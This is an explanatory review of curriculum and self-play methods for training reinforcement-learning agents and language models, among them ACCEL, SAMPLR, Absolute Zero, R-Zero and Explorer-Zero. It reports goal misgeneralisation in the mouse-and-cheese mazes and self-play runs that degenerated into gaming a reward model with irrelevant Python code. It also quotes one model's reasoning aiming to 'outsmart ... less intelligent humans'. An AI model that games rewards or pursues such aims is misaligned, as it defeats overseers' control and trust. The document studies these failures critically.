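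In CarRacing, the robust variant trained on less data than the original, making half as many updates, but still scored significantly higher on the Formula 1 tracks. In mazes, both versions did better after 250 million steps than PAIRED had after 3 billion. Jiang and colleagues also tried a hybrid that kept the selection rule but replaced the random generator with PAIRED's adversary. On the Formula 1 tracks, the hybrid did much better than PAIRED alone but worse than plain random training. In that game, at least, the selection rule repaired some of the harm the adversary did, but a developer would have done better without the adversary.

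Like PAIRED's guarantee, this one applies only at an equilibrium that training may never reach. It also assumes that the rule picks the levels with the highest true regret. In practice, the rule can pick only from the levels the generator produces, and it has to estimate their regret.

### Building on old levels

A random generator starts afresh with each draw, so it can't build on a good maze once it has made one. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, add random editing to robust replay. Their method, ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), usually starts from very simple levels such as empty rooms, and then repeats these steps:

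1. The student trains on a stored level with high estimated regret.
2. A program makes a handful of random changes to that level, such as adding or removing blocks or moving the goal.
3. The student plays the edited level without training on it.
4. If the edited level's estimated regret is high enough, the program stores it, and may later replay it and edit it again.

No model learns to make the edits, despite the word "adversarially". Most of the edits are probably useless. The method keeps the few edited levels that raise the student's regret and edits them again, so the levels grow more complex as the student improves.

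Parker-Holder and colleagues tested their students on mazes of 51 by 51 squares, far larger than any the students had trained on. ACCEL's students solved 53% of them and those trained by robust replay solved 25%, while the other methods failed. The researchers also trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk over stumps, pits and stairs. ACCEL reached about 75% of the best possible performance, almost three times replay's figure. But on the most extreme terrain, ACCEL succeeded in 12% of attempts, against 1% for replay.

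For the walking robot, starting with simple levels mattered more than editing levels. Starting with simple levels may not always be possible, because a level that is easy to play can be complicated to design. Parker-Holder and colleagues give hide-and-seek as an example.

ACCEL also assumes that a level one small edit away from a high-regret level probably has high regret too. This is doubtful in Mead and colleagues' mazes, which have a key and a locked door, because adding a single block can close the last way around the door and make a level much harder.

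### What the regret estimates measured

Replay and ACCEL both depend on estimates of regret, and Rutherford and colleagues tested whether these estimates identify levels worth training on. They used their simulator of a robot that navigates by laser range readings. They ran the best student produced by replay with MaxMC on random levels, and from these selected 2,500 spread evenly over ten bands of solve rate between 0 and 1. They then ran the student on those levels again and compared each level's estimated regret with its solve rate and its learnability, p(1-p).

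MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight correlation with solve rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that many mastered levels ranked alongside half-learned ones. The students therefore spent a significant part of their training on levels they had already mastered. In a multi-robot version of the simulator, the methods that used these estimates did no better than training on random levels.

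Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the student's poor predictions are the cause, because a robot that sees so little of its surroundings can't judge how well it will do. Suppose two levels look identical from the starting point, and the student always solves one but solves the other only half the time. It might reasonably predict a score of 0.75 on both. If its highest score on each is 1, MaxMC estimates a regret of 0.25 for both at the start, although the true figures could be 0 and 0.5. A similar-looking level that the student has never solved gets 0 - 0.75 = -0.75, which ranks it below the level the student always solves.

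Their alternative, Sampling For Learnability, doesn't estimate regret at all. With the default settings, it works like this:

1. A program generates 5,000 random levels.
2. The student plays them for 2,000 time steps without training, which gives a solve rate p for each level.
3. The program keeps the 1,000 levels with the highest p(1-p).
4. The student trains for 50 rounds on batches that are half selected levels and half new random ones. Then the process starts again.

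This method gives up the minimax-regret guarantee, and training on a batch that is half random goes against the theory behind robust replay. It also needs a fast simulator, because the student plays thousands of levels without learning from them. In two of the four test environments, Rutherford and colleagues gave it fewer updates so that its total computing time matched a rival method's.

They also changed how they test the result. Earlier work had mostly used a few hand-designed levels, which they consider arbitrary and a poor test of whether a student copes with bad cases. They generate 10,000 random solvable levels and give the student ten attempts at each. They then rerun the student on the levels where it did worst, such as the bottom 1%. They count only the second run, because the student did badly on some of those levels by chance.

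The new test revealed differences between the methods. In single-robot navigation, all the methods had similar success rates over the full 10,000 levels, but students trained on levels with high p(1-p) did better on their worst levels. In ordinary mazes, most methods performed about equally on the hand-designed levels, but selection by p(1-p) was again clearly ahead on the worst cases.

Only one other method, the 1-p score restricted to solvable levels, matched it on both the worst-case and the hand-designed navigation levels. On those solvable levels, 1-p is close to true regret, so Rutherford and colleagues conclude that regret is a sound objective and that the estimates of it are at fault. That seems right, but 1-p did poorly without the restriction, so its success depended on the restriction as much as on the score. A program can check whether a robot navigation level has a path to the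 goal, but many other tasks have no such check for solvability.

### Levels that random search rarely finds

Mead and colleagues think the usual estimates are also biased against hard levels. Positive value loss rewards moments when the student does better than it predicted, but on a hard level the student is more likely to do worse. MaxMC needs at least one high-scoring attempt, which is unlikely on the hardest levels. Their own estimate is based on drops in the student's predicted score, and it improved both replay and ACCEL in ordinary mazes without a learned generator. It helped most in mazes with a key and a locked door. Replay did extremely badly there with either of the older estimates, but with the new one it beat every other method except their learned generator.

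Selection by p(1-p) did poorly in the same mazes, so it isn't a general replacement for regret. Mead and colleagues suggest this is because it depends only on the final outcome. If a student finds the key every time but reaches the goal only once in 20 attempts, p is 0.05 and learnability is 0.0475. That is less than a fifth of the value for a maze the student solves half the time, although the student may be close to learning the maze.

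Better scores don't help if the right levels rarely come up. When Mead and colleagues enlarged the training mazes from 13 squares across to 17 and then 21, replay and ACCEL fell well behind the learned generator, even with the improved estimate. However, they compared the methods by number of student updates, and training with the learned generator takes about four times as long. They concede that replay may be the better choice for small environments.

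*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) reports a more serious failure in Craftax, a survival game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight through dungeons. Neither replay nor selection by p(1-p) did better than ordinary training on random worlds, which reached an average score of 41.59. A student that also trained on levels written by a language model scored 48.55. It beat one type of late-game enemy in 15% of games, while students trained by the other methods never beat it.

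The comparison is a little unfair to the selection rules, which could choose only among different terrains, while the language model could also change the rules of the game and give the player better equipment at the start. When Mitsides and colleagues let the language model set only the goal of each level, the score fell to 42.82. They also used p(1-p) to choose which levels the language model built on and which the student replayed, so the result is evidence against random generation more than against selection rules. It isn't evidence for a learned adversary either, because the language model didn't train during the experiment and had no reward to exploit.

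Selecting levels by p(1-p) can mean endlessly choosing ones that work like the coin flip. To prevent this, Mitsides and colleagues suggest also measuring how fast the solve rate is changing, which would be zero on such levels.

### The mouse and the cheese

Selection can also affect which goal a student learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that heads for the corner scores almost as well as one that heads for the cheese. If the cheese is somewhere else after training, the corner-seeking mouse will still find its way through the maze, but it will go to the corner. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where a student keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to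 pursue a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training.

Only levels with the cheese away from the corner can correct the mistake. We call these revealing levels. More exactly, a level is revealing if some policy that is perfect at reaching the corner gets a cheese score more than a constant C below the best possible. Scores range from 0 to 1. Let α be the share of revealing levels in training and β their share after deployment. Training rarely finds the best policy, so we assume it finds one whose average score is within a small tolerance ε of the best.

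The first theorem concerns training on a fixed distribution, as in domain randomisation. If α is no larger than the tolerance ε, at least one policy within that tolerance pursues the corner perfectly and, after deployment, falls short of the best cheese score by more than βC. This policy is within the tolerance because a mouse that ignores the cheese loses at most 1 point on each revealing level, and so at most α on average. For example, if 1% of training levels are revealing, the mouse loses at most 0.01, which a tolerance of 0.02 would allow. If 90% of levels are revealing after deployment and C is 0.8, the same mouse loses more than 0.72.

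The second theorem is about minimax regret. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its score after deployment is within ε of the best, whatever the mix of levels. The mouse sees the whole maze, so one policy could be perfect on every level, and the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A corner-seeking mouse has high regret on revealing levels, and an adversary can train it on those levels alone, however rare they were originally.

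The contrast is slightly weaker than it sounds. The first theorem shows only that a misgeneralising policy is possible, not that training will find it. The second assumes that the adversary can find the revealing levels and that the reward is correct on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show that this second guarantee weakens in proportion to the adversary's shortcomings. If the student can't see the whole level, the guarantee must also allow for regret that no policy can avoid.

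They then tested random training, robust replay and ACCEL in three kinds of maze. In Cheese in the Corner, the wrong goal is to reach the corner. In Cheese on a Dish, it is to reach a dish that usually has the cheese on it. In Keys and Chests, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is useful. Revealing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that keeps collecting keys wastes time. They varied the share of revealing levels in the underlying distribution from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and used only revealing levels in the final test.

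For random training to work, about 10% of levels had to be revealing in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. With smaller shares, the students did well on ordinary levels but pursued the wrong goal on revealing ones. In Cheese in the Corner, every selection method worked with 1%, and some worked with less, because they trained the students on revealing levels far more often than random draws would have.

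The strongest combination was ACCEL with a regret score based on each level's true best result, which a separate program calculated. It stayed robust in all three mazes even when only 1 level in 100,000 was revealing. In these runs, ACCEL's edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a revealing one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that when edits can do this, ACCEL can prevent misgeneralisation even if the original distribution contains no revealing levels.

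When the regret score used the student's highest recorded score on each level instead, ACCEL did worse than random training in Keys and Chests. Chests are scarce on revealing levels, so the student seldom scores high there by chance, and its highest recorded score stays too low. Suppose each chest is worth 1 point and the student typically opens one of the three on a revealing level. If it has never opened more, the estimated regret is 1 - 1 = 0, although the true regret is 3 - 1 = 2. On an ordinary level where it has once opened three chests and averages two, the estimate is 3 - 2 = 1, so the rule prefers the ordinary level. The biased estimates hurt ACCEL more than plain replay, apparently because ACCEL's greater flexibility let it follow them further.

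This failure is troubling because the method's appeal is that no part of it is rewarded for cheating. The student was weak on revealing levels, which kept its record there low, and the selection rule could not detect the weakness from that low record.

### Rare events that the student can't see

Selection can safely show the mouse far more misplaced cheese than it would normally meet, because the mouse can see where the cheese is. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) describes what happens when the important fact is hidden. Suppose a self-driving car trains on roads that may have invisible ice. A selection rule might choose icy roads often because they are hard. The car would then learn to drive as if ice were common, and would drive very slowly in good weather.

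The reasoning is Bayesian. After a history of observations τ, the probability that the student is on level θ is

P(θ | τ) ∝ P(θ) P(τ | θ),

and selection changes P(θ), the frequency of each level. If τ is enough to identify the level, this makes no difference, provided that every level still appears sometimes. Otherwise it can change which action is best. If 1% of roads are icy but selection raises that to 50%, a student on an ordinary-looking road will act as though the chance of ice were 50%.

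Jiang and colleagues first demonstrated the problem in a game where the student crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana, without seeing which is correct. The apple is correct 70% of the time and earns 3 points, while the banana is correct 30% of the time and earns 10. Always choosing the banana is best because it earns an average of 3.0 points, compared with 2.1 for the apple. Robust replay kept changing the mix of correct fruits to raise regret, so the best choice kept changing too, and the student did even worse than one trained on random levels. The simplest remedy is to take the hidden fact out of the rule's control. The student did best when the correct fruit followed its true frequencies and selection affected only the rooms.

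This remedy works less well for ice, because a car that meets ice only at its true frequency gets little practice on it. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose a correction called SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), which lets the rule choose icy roads but changes what the student learns from them:

1. The student drives on the selected road.
2. At each moment, a second simulator copies the exact physical state of the car and redraws the ice, using the true frequencies and what the drive so far has revealed.
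3. The second simulator applies the student's action and calculates the reward and the next state.
4. The student trains on that result instead of what happened on the selected road.

The car thus gets into skids and other situations that ice causes, but it learns from outcomes that occur at their true frequency. In theory, the resulting policy is optimal for the true distribution in every situation that training reaches. If the rule also finds the highest-regret levels, the policy is close to optimal even on rare levels.

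The table gives average scores on the Formula 1 tracks with invisible ice. In the normal conditions, about 6% of the track is icy on average.

| Ice on the track | Random | Robust replay | Replay, ice at true frequency | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | -76 | -115 | -79 | -1 |
| 80% | -131 | -151 | -139 | -111 |

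Robust replay came last in every row. It chose less ice than random training did, so the problem wasn't that it made the car too cautious. Jiang and colleagues think this is because ice-free tracks allow higher scores and therefore more regret. A developer therefore can't assume that selection will make dangerous conditions too common in training, since it may also make them too rare. SAMPLR did better than the other methods on very icy tracks and lost almost no performance in normal conditions.

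The correction requires a simulator that can restart from any exact state and the true frequency of whatever is hidden. Games of chance have known odds, and weather records might supply the frequency of ice. In other cases, a developer who chose adaptive selection because nobody knew how often each situation occurs would still have to estimate those frequencies.

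## The case for letting the student set its own tasks

A random generator needs a short list of things to vary, such as where the walls of a maze go. Nobody has such a list for programming or mathematics problems, where almost every random string of symbols is nonsense. A language model can write these problems, and some researchers think the student itself should write them. They argue that the student improves with every update and will eventually outgrow a stock of human problems, which has a fixed range of difficulty. A student that writes its own problems can write harder ones as it gets better. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, reason that a steady supply of harder data would be possible if the dataset were itself a learner.

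A student that sets its own tasks might write problems that have no answer, or it might get an answer wrong and then train on its mistake. How serious these risks are depends largely on where the correct answers come from.

### Tasks the proposer has already done

The idea is older than today's language models. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017), Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues trained two policies, Alice and Bob, that take turns controlling the same simulated body. Alice acts, then stops. In one version, the environment resets and Bob has to reach the state in which Alice stopped. In another, Bob takes over where Alice stopped and has to return the environment to its starting state.

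In the first version, every task is solvable because Alice has just done it with the same body from the same starting point. If the environment responds predictably to actions, Bob can succeed by repeating Alice's moves. The second version also assumes that Bob can undo whatever Alice does. If Alice could smash a vase, Bob would face an impossible task, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues use this version only in environments that are reversible or nearly so.

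A solvable task can still be useless, and Alice's reward is meant to deal with that. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, then Bob's reward is -γt_B and Alice's is

γ max(0, t_B - t_A),

where γ only sets the scale. If Bob fails, t_B is the number of steps left in the episode after Alice's turn. Suppose the limit is 100 steps and γ is 1. If Alice sets a task in 10 steps and Bob fails, Alice earns 90 - 10 = 80. If Alice takes 30 steps and Bob fails, the reward is only 70 - 30 = 40. Alice therefore does best with the shortest task that Bob can't do, much as PAIRED's adversary does best with the easiest maze that the student fails.

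Sukhbaatar and colleagues also give an equilibrium argument, for environments with a finite number of states and predictable transitions. Suppose neither policy can gain by changing alone. Alice must then be getting no reward, because she is rewarded only on tasks where Bob is slower than she is, and Bob could gain on those by taking a faster route. If Bob were slow on a task that Alice never sets, Alice could gain by setting it and taking the fastest route. Bob must therefore know the fastest way from any state to any other. PAIRED needed an extra condition to rule out tasks that nobody sets or learns, because its adversary and antagonist had to change together. Here the condition holds automatically, because Alice both chooses the task and performs it. Like PAIRED's theorem, though, the argument doesn't show that training reaches the equilibrium.

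A small experiment shows why it helps if the proposer learns too. In a corridor with 25 positions, a proposer, Alice, that moved at random gave Bob useful practice at first but later held Bob back, because random steps rarely lead far and so Bob never practised long trips. A trained Alice set longer trips as Bob improved.

*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) applied the method to a simulated robot arm. Alice moves objects around a table for a fixed time, and Bob has to recreate the result from the same starting arrangement. When Bob fails, it trains partly by imitating Alice's moves, the remedy Mediratta and colleagues later tried for PAIRED. Bob learned to stack blocks and set a table, although nobody had designed either as a training task.

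Even here, people had to write rules about which goals were worth setting, because Alice's performance proved only that a goal was reachable, and a goal that amounts to doing nothing is reachable too. The episode ended if Alice moved nothing or knocked an object off the table, and Alice lost three points for leaving an object outside a permitted area.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao and colleagues brought self-set tasks to language models with Absolute Zero, in which one model both sets the tasks and solves them. Each task starts from a program, an input and the resulting output. The model is given part of this and has to work out the rest. In deduction tasks, it predicts the output. In abduction tasks, it finds an input that would produce a given output. In induction tasks, it is given several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes a program that also has to work on hidden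 examples.

Training repeats these steps:

1. The model, prompted as proposer, sees a few earlier tasks and writes a different program and an input. For an induction task, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. Python runs the program. The software rejects it if it crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, the output becomes part of the task.
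3. The same model, now prompted as solver, attempts the task, and Python checks its answers.
4. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 - p, where p is the solve rate, or nothing if p is 0 or 1. Badly formatted responses lose points in both roles.
5. A single update trains the model in both roles, and valid tasks go into the store that supplies the examples for step 1.

The store can start with just one program, which returns its input unchanged.

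Running the program in Python proves that an answer exists, but this is a weaker guarantee than Alice's. Alice showed that a body like Bob's could do the task, whereas a program can easily calculate something that no language model could work out without running code. Abduction tasks can be harder still, because many calculations are easy to run forwards and very hard to reverse. Absolute Zero relies on its reward to discourage such tasks, and sets it to zero when every attempt fails.

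The two runs in step 2 are there to exclude programs with random results, such as the coin flip that earns the same reward as a half-learned task. But a program that tosses a fair coin would still pass half the time, because two tosses agree that often. A program with no randomness can cause the same problem. If it runs a very long calculation on the input and returns the last digit, the solver can only guess, and the proposer earns 0.9, as it would for the roll of a ten-sided die. Zhao and colleagues don't describe a drift towards such programs. Their examples are ordinary exercises, such as manipulating text or finding the area of a triangle from its sides.

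The table shows average scores on human-written tests before and after training. The first three models are versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, and B stands for billions of parameters.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Coder, 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen Coder, 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen Coder, 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
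| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

The larger Qwen models gained more, mostly in mathematics, although all the training tasks were about code. The 7B model scored 50.4, while the best comparable model trained on human problems scored 48.6 after using 57,000 of them. But that model had started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 when it started from the same model. On Llama, a method that used human problems also gained more than Absolute Zero, 4.5 points against 3.2. Even so, a model trained without human problems came close to models trained on thousands of them.

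It's less clear how much the proposer's reward contributed. When Zhao and colleagues trained the ordinary 7B model only as a solver and prompted it to propose tasks, it scored 45.4, compared with 46.8 when it was trained in both roles. Leaving earlier tasks out of the proposer's prompt lowered the score by 3.0 points, and using only deduction tasks lowered it by 3.5. Task variety seems to have mattered more than learning to propose. This doesn't refute the argument about keeping pace, because the model proposing the tasks was still the current student and changed as it learned to solve them.

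Zhao and colleagues also report that in several cases the Llama model wrote alarming things in its reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment". In the example they quote, the model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They give no count of such cases and don't connect them with any harmful action, so this is poor evidence that the model had acquired such an aim. But the rewards depended only on tasks, answers and format, so nothing in training discouraged such reasoning. Zhao and colleagues conclude that self-set tasks reduce the need for people to write problems but not the need for oversight.

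### When no program can check the answer

Python can't work out the answer to a mathematics question in plain English. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, let the student vote on it. They make two copies of a base model and train one as proposer and the other as solver. Each iteration has three stages:

1. The proposer trains for five steps while the solver stays fixed. The solver answers each new question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, the answer that training treats as correct. If a is the share of answers that match the label, the proposer earns 1 - 2|a - 0.5|, minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch.
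2. The proposer writes 8,000 questions, and a program keeps those for which between three and seven of the ten answers match the label.
3. The solver trains for 15 steps on these questions, earning 1 for each answer that matches the label and 0 otherwise.

The quantity a measures only agreement among the solver's answers, though it looks like a solve rate. Suppose the right answer to a question is 14, but the solver answers 12 five times, 14 three times and something else twice. The label is then 12, agreement is 0.5, the proposer gets the full reward and the question passes the filter. Training then makes the solver more likely to answer 12. The questions that earn the proposer the highest reward are also ones on which the solver is unsure, so its majority answer is less reliable there than on easy questions.

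Huang and colleagues reply that the filter also serves as quality control, because very low agreement is often a sign of an ambiguous question. Removing the filter lowered the average from 49.1 to 47.4 in mathematics and from 31.2 to 26.7 in general reasoning.

Despite its faulty labels, R-Zero worked for a while. Over three iterations, the 4B model's average on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1. Training on questions from an untrained proposer raised it only to 45.0, so training the proposer appears to matter more here than in Absolute Zero. The 4B model also improved on tests of general reasoning. When Huang and colleagues allowed questions on any subject, an 8B model did slightly better on most tests than one trained only on mathematics.

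Kuba and colleagues go further and let the student set tasks that have no single right answer, such as a request to compare two kinds of school. One 3B Llama model acts as both the proposer, which writes the instructions, and the solver, which responds to them. A reward model, a separate model trained to predict which responses people prefer, scores each response. The solver receives the score and the proposer receives its negative, so the proposer is rewarded for finding the instructions that the solver handles worst. A penalty keeps the model close to its original behavior, partly to stop the proposer from producing meaningless text.

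That wasn't always enough, and some runs degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". In a common pattern, the solver answered most instructions with Python code, useful or not, because the reward model scored code highly. The researchers then added a quality reward. The original model, before any self-play, rates each exchange from 0 to 7 on criteria such as whether the instruction is clear and the response is helpful. The proposer and solver both receive this rating on top of their other reward, which gives them a shared incentive to produce sensible exchanges. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

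The Python habit appeared with one particular reward model. With the better one used in the main tests, leaving out the quality reward made little difference when self-play started from the original model. The trained models beat the original in 40.6% of comparisons with the quality reward and 40.1% without it, while training on Alpaca, an existing collection of instructions, gave 40.9%. (Ties don't count as wins, and the original model would win a third of comparisons against itself.) The quality reward mattered more when self-play followed training on Alpaca, where the win rate rose to 43.1% with it and slipped to 40.0% without it.

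The published sample prompts suggest that the proposer was moving towards impossible tasks, as a worst-case adversary tends to. After 500 iterations, it generated an ordinary question about Montessori classrooms. After 1,000, it generated a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 meters using only a 12-liter scuba tank, and after 1,500, a request for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. The solver described the last two tasks as extremely challenging, if not impossible.

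### Labels decay and questions repeat

The argument for self-set tasks depends on long-run results, and R-Zero's were disappointing. The table tracks the 4B model and gives two estimates of how many of its majority-vote labels were correct, one with GPT-4o as the judge and one with Gemini.

| Solver steps | Mathematics score | Correct labels (GPT-4o) | Correct labels (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
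| 30 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
| 45 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
| 60 | 46.5 | not measured | 42% |

The judges' estimates of label accuracy differ, but all show a large decline. Part of the reason is that the questions got harder. GPT-4o, again the judge, marked 59% of the step 15 solver's answers correct on the first set and 47% on the third. A version in which one model played both roles had even worse labels and declined from the second iteration onwards.

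Huang and colleagues doubt that bad labels are the main cause of the falling score. A 0.6B model peaked when 71% of its labels were right and then declined, whereas the 4B model was still improving when 49% were right. No single level of accuracy triggers the decline, then, but errors may still do harm, since small models may tolerate fewer of them. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model also loses variety when it trains only on its own output.

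*R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) provides strong evidence for that suspicion. Over five iterations of R-Zero, the 4B model's score peaked at 49.1 and then fell to 42.9, almost back to where it began. The share of new questions that GPT-4o classified as equivalent to earlier ones rose from 71% to 84% over the same period, even though R-Zero's own repetition penalty was falling, which would normally mean that the questions were becoming more varied.

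The penalty missed the repetition for two reasons. It compared questions only within a batch, so the proposer could return to a theme from an earlier iteration without being penalized. It also compared only their wording. One question might ask how many chickens and rabbits a farmer has, given the number of heads and legs, while another asks about cars and motorcycles, given the number of vehicles and wheels. The two questions share few words, but the solver needs the same pair of equations for both.

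R-Diverse addresses each problem. A coding model writes a short program to solve each question, with plain variables in place of the chickens and cars. Another model converts each program into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two programs are. The proposer loses reward if a question's program is too similar to any one program from earlier iterations, or to the whole collection on average. To keep the solver from forgetting old questions, 30% of its training is on them.

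With these changes, the 4B model improved over all five iterations and reached 52.6. It reached 49.6 without the memory of earlier questions, and 50.5 with the memory but without the comparison of programs. R-Diverse still takes its labels from a majority vote, so its success supports Huang and colleagues' view that wrong labels weren't the main problem. But GPT-4o still classed 53% of the questions in the last iteration as duplicates. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may not work for subjects that are hard to express as code, because it describes each question by a program.

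### Whether self-play adds new ability

The student's scores could rise because it has learned to solve new problems, or only because it more reliably solves problems it already solved occasionally. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Training can make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose the original model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0.2%. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 16% to about 40%. With 200 attempts per problem, both models almost certainly solve the first, but the chance of solving the second falls from 98% to 33%.

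Chae and colleagues ran this comparison on the 3B and 7B versions of Absolute Zero. The trained models did better than the original models with few attempts but worse with many, which fits the second explanation. But the gap at many attempts wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment gives no firm evidence that self-play narrowed the models. It also doesn't show that self-play added anything new.

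They also argue that it can't. In simplified form, each update changes the probability of an answer y to a task x by

π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x) · w(x, y) / Z(x),

where the weight w is larger for answers that earned more reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If an answer starts with probability zero, multiplying leaves it at zero. By this reasoning, self-play can never reach an answer that was impossible for the original model, no matter who sets the tasks.

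This is mathematically correct but less restrictive than it sounds. Language models give almost every string of text some tiny probability, so the zero case rarely arises. Chae and colleagues therefore add a version for very unlikely answers, in which one update can multiply their total probability by at most some factor C, and conclude that the total stays negligible. But if C is 1.1, the bound after 100 updates is almost 14,000 times the starting value, which rules out very little. The formula also treats each task separately, whereas a neural network that learns one task often gets better at others.

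The entropy measurements are more worrying for the idea of endless self-improvement. The model's outputs became less varied as training went on, a familiar pattern called entropy collapse. The decline was slower in a 3B model whose proposer role was not trained, perhaps because only one role was pushing the shared weights towards a few favored outputs. Training the proposer may therefore improve the tasks now but reduce exploration later.

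### Acting out the task first

Defenders of self-set tasks have a good reply to much of this, which is to return to Alice. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, a paper from October 2026, train language models to act in simulated environments: a household, a set of science experiments and a collection of phone-style apps called AppWorld. The proposer has to carry out its own task before it can set it:

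1. The proposer explores the environment and announces a task it intends to do.
2. It does the task. Along the way it can mark subtasks as complete, and the software records the state of the environment each time.
3. It writes a final description of the task, and the software records the final state.
4. The solver starts from the original state and sees only the description. It earns 1 if it ends with the same changes to the environment, and otherwise the fraction of subtasks it completed.

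The recorded state replaces the majority vote, and the proposer has shown that this state is reachable. Partial credit helps when all of the solver's attempts fail, because the solver can still compare attempts that completed different numbers of subtasks. The proposer earns the most reward when the solver succeeds half the time, with small bonuses for marking subtasks and using many kinds of action.

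The table shows success rates for household and science agents with 4B parameters and an AppWorld agent with 30B. For the third row, Liu and colleagues adapted R-Zero by treating the most common final state among the solver's attempts as correct.

| Training | Household | Science | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 7% | 25% |
| Human tasks | 96% | 50% | 63% |
| R-Zero | 24% | 25% | 47% |
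| Explorer-Zero | 85% | 43% | 60% |
| Explorer-Zero, then human tasks | 99% | 63% | 69% |

They also tested the parts separately. When the proposer wrote tasks without acting them out, and a majority vote again decided the answer, the solver succeeded 29% of the time on AppWorld. Acting the tasks out raised this to 46%, and adding subtasks raised it to 60%. The 29% may be an unusually weak baseline, since their version of R-Zero also relies on a majority vote and scored 47%. The evidence for subtasks looks stronger, but the experiment changed both the tasks and the solver's reward, so it doesn't show which change mattered.

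A bonus for subtasks gives the proposer a reason to add unnecessary ones. Liu and colleagues checked for this by tracing which of the proposer's actions contributed to the final result. A larger share contributed with the bonus than without it, which suggests that the extra subtasks were mostly genuine.

The task descriptions are less reliable, because acting out a task proves that it is possible but doesn't ensure that the instructions are fair. A proposer might put an apple in the fridge and then describe the task as putting some food away. The recorded state accurately shows what the proposer did, but a solver that reasonably puts bread in the cupboard fails. A filter checks that every object in the description appeared in the proposer's attempt, but it doesn't catch vague wording. And if the solver guesses the intended meaning half the time, the proposer gets its highest reward for difficulty.

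Liu and colleagues mention other recent systems that address the same concerns in different ways. J-Zero trains a judge alongside the proposer and solver, so that self-play can include open-ended tasks. SPADE generates whole environments and favors those where a hint makes a large difference to the solver's performance. This resembles PAIRED, except that a solver with the hint takes the place of the antagonist.

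### Small models and short runs

All of these experiments are small by the standards of the systems that the argument is ultimately about.

| System | Model sizes | Length of run |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 3B to 14B | more than 200 steps |
| R-Zero | 0.6B to 8B | up to 60 solver steps |
| Language Self-Play | 3B | samples up to 1,500 iterations |
| R-Diverse | 4B and 8B | 75 solver steps |
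| Explorer-Zero | 4B and 30B | 200 steps before training on human tasks |

Larger models seem to do better when they set their own tasks. In Absolute Zero, the 3B model levelled off after about 200 steps, while the 7B and 14B models continued to improve on tasks like those they trained on. In R-Zero, the 0.6B model peaked after 15 steps and the 4B model after 45. When Li and colleagues extended R-Zero to 75 steps, the 4B model lost nearly all of its gains, but the 8B model kept more than half. This trend is some evidence that self-set tasks work best for the most capable models, although it rests on a handful of models, most of them from one family.

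The short runs are a bigger limitation. R-Zero showed no decline until step 45, so a shorter run would have missed it. R-Diverse rose steadily for 75 steps, which shows that it delays the decline but not that it prevents it. None of these experiments tests the argument's boldest claim, that models will need to set their own tasks once they surpass the people who write problems. Human tasks still gave better results than self-set ones in all three of Explorer-Zero's environments.

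For now, self-set tasks look most useful as preparation for human ones. Training with R-Zero and then on human problems beat training on human problems alone by up to 2.4 points for the 4B model and 3.7 for the 8B model. The gain was larger in Explorer-Zero's science environment, where success rose from 50% to 63%. However, the combined method trained for longer in that comparison, with 200 steps on self-set tasks and then 150 on human ones, and the extra steps may account for some of the improvement.

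## The case for a separate teacher model

Most of the proposers in the last section earned their reward mainly from the student's solve rate. Some researchers think solve rate is the wrong measure. Suppose a developer wants a student that can prove geometry theorems, and the student solves half of its geometry exercises and half of its long multiplication exercises. Any rule based only on solve rates scores both kinds of exercise the same, though only the geometry exercises are likely to help.

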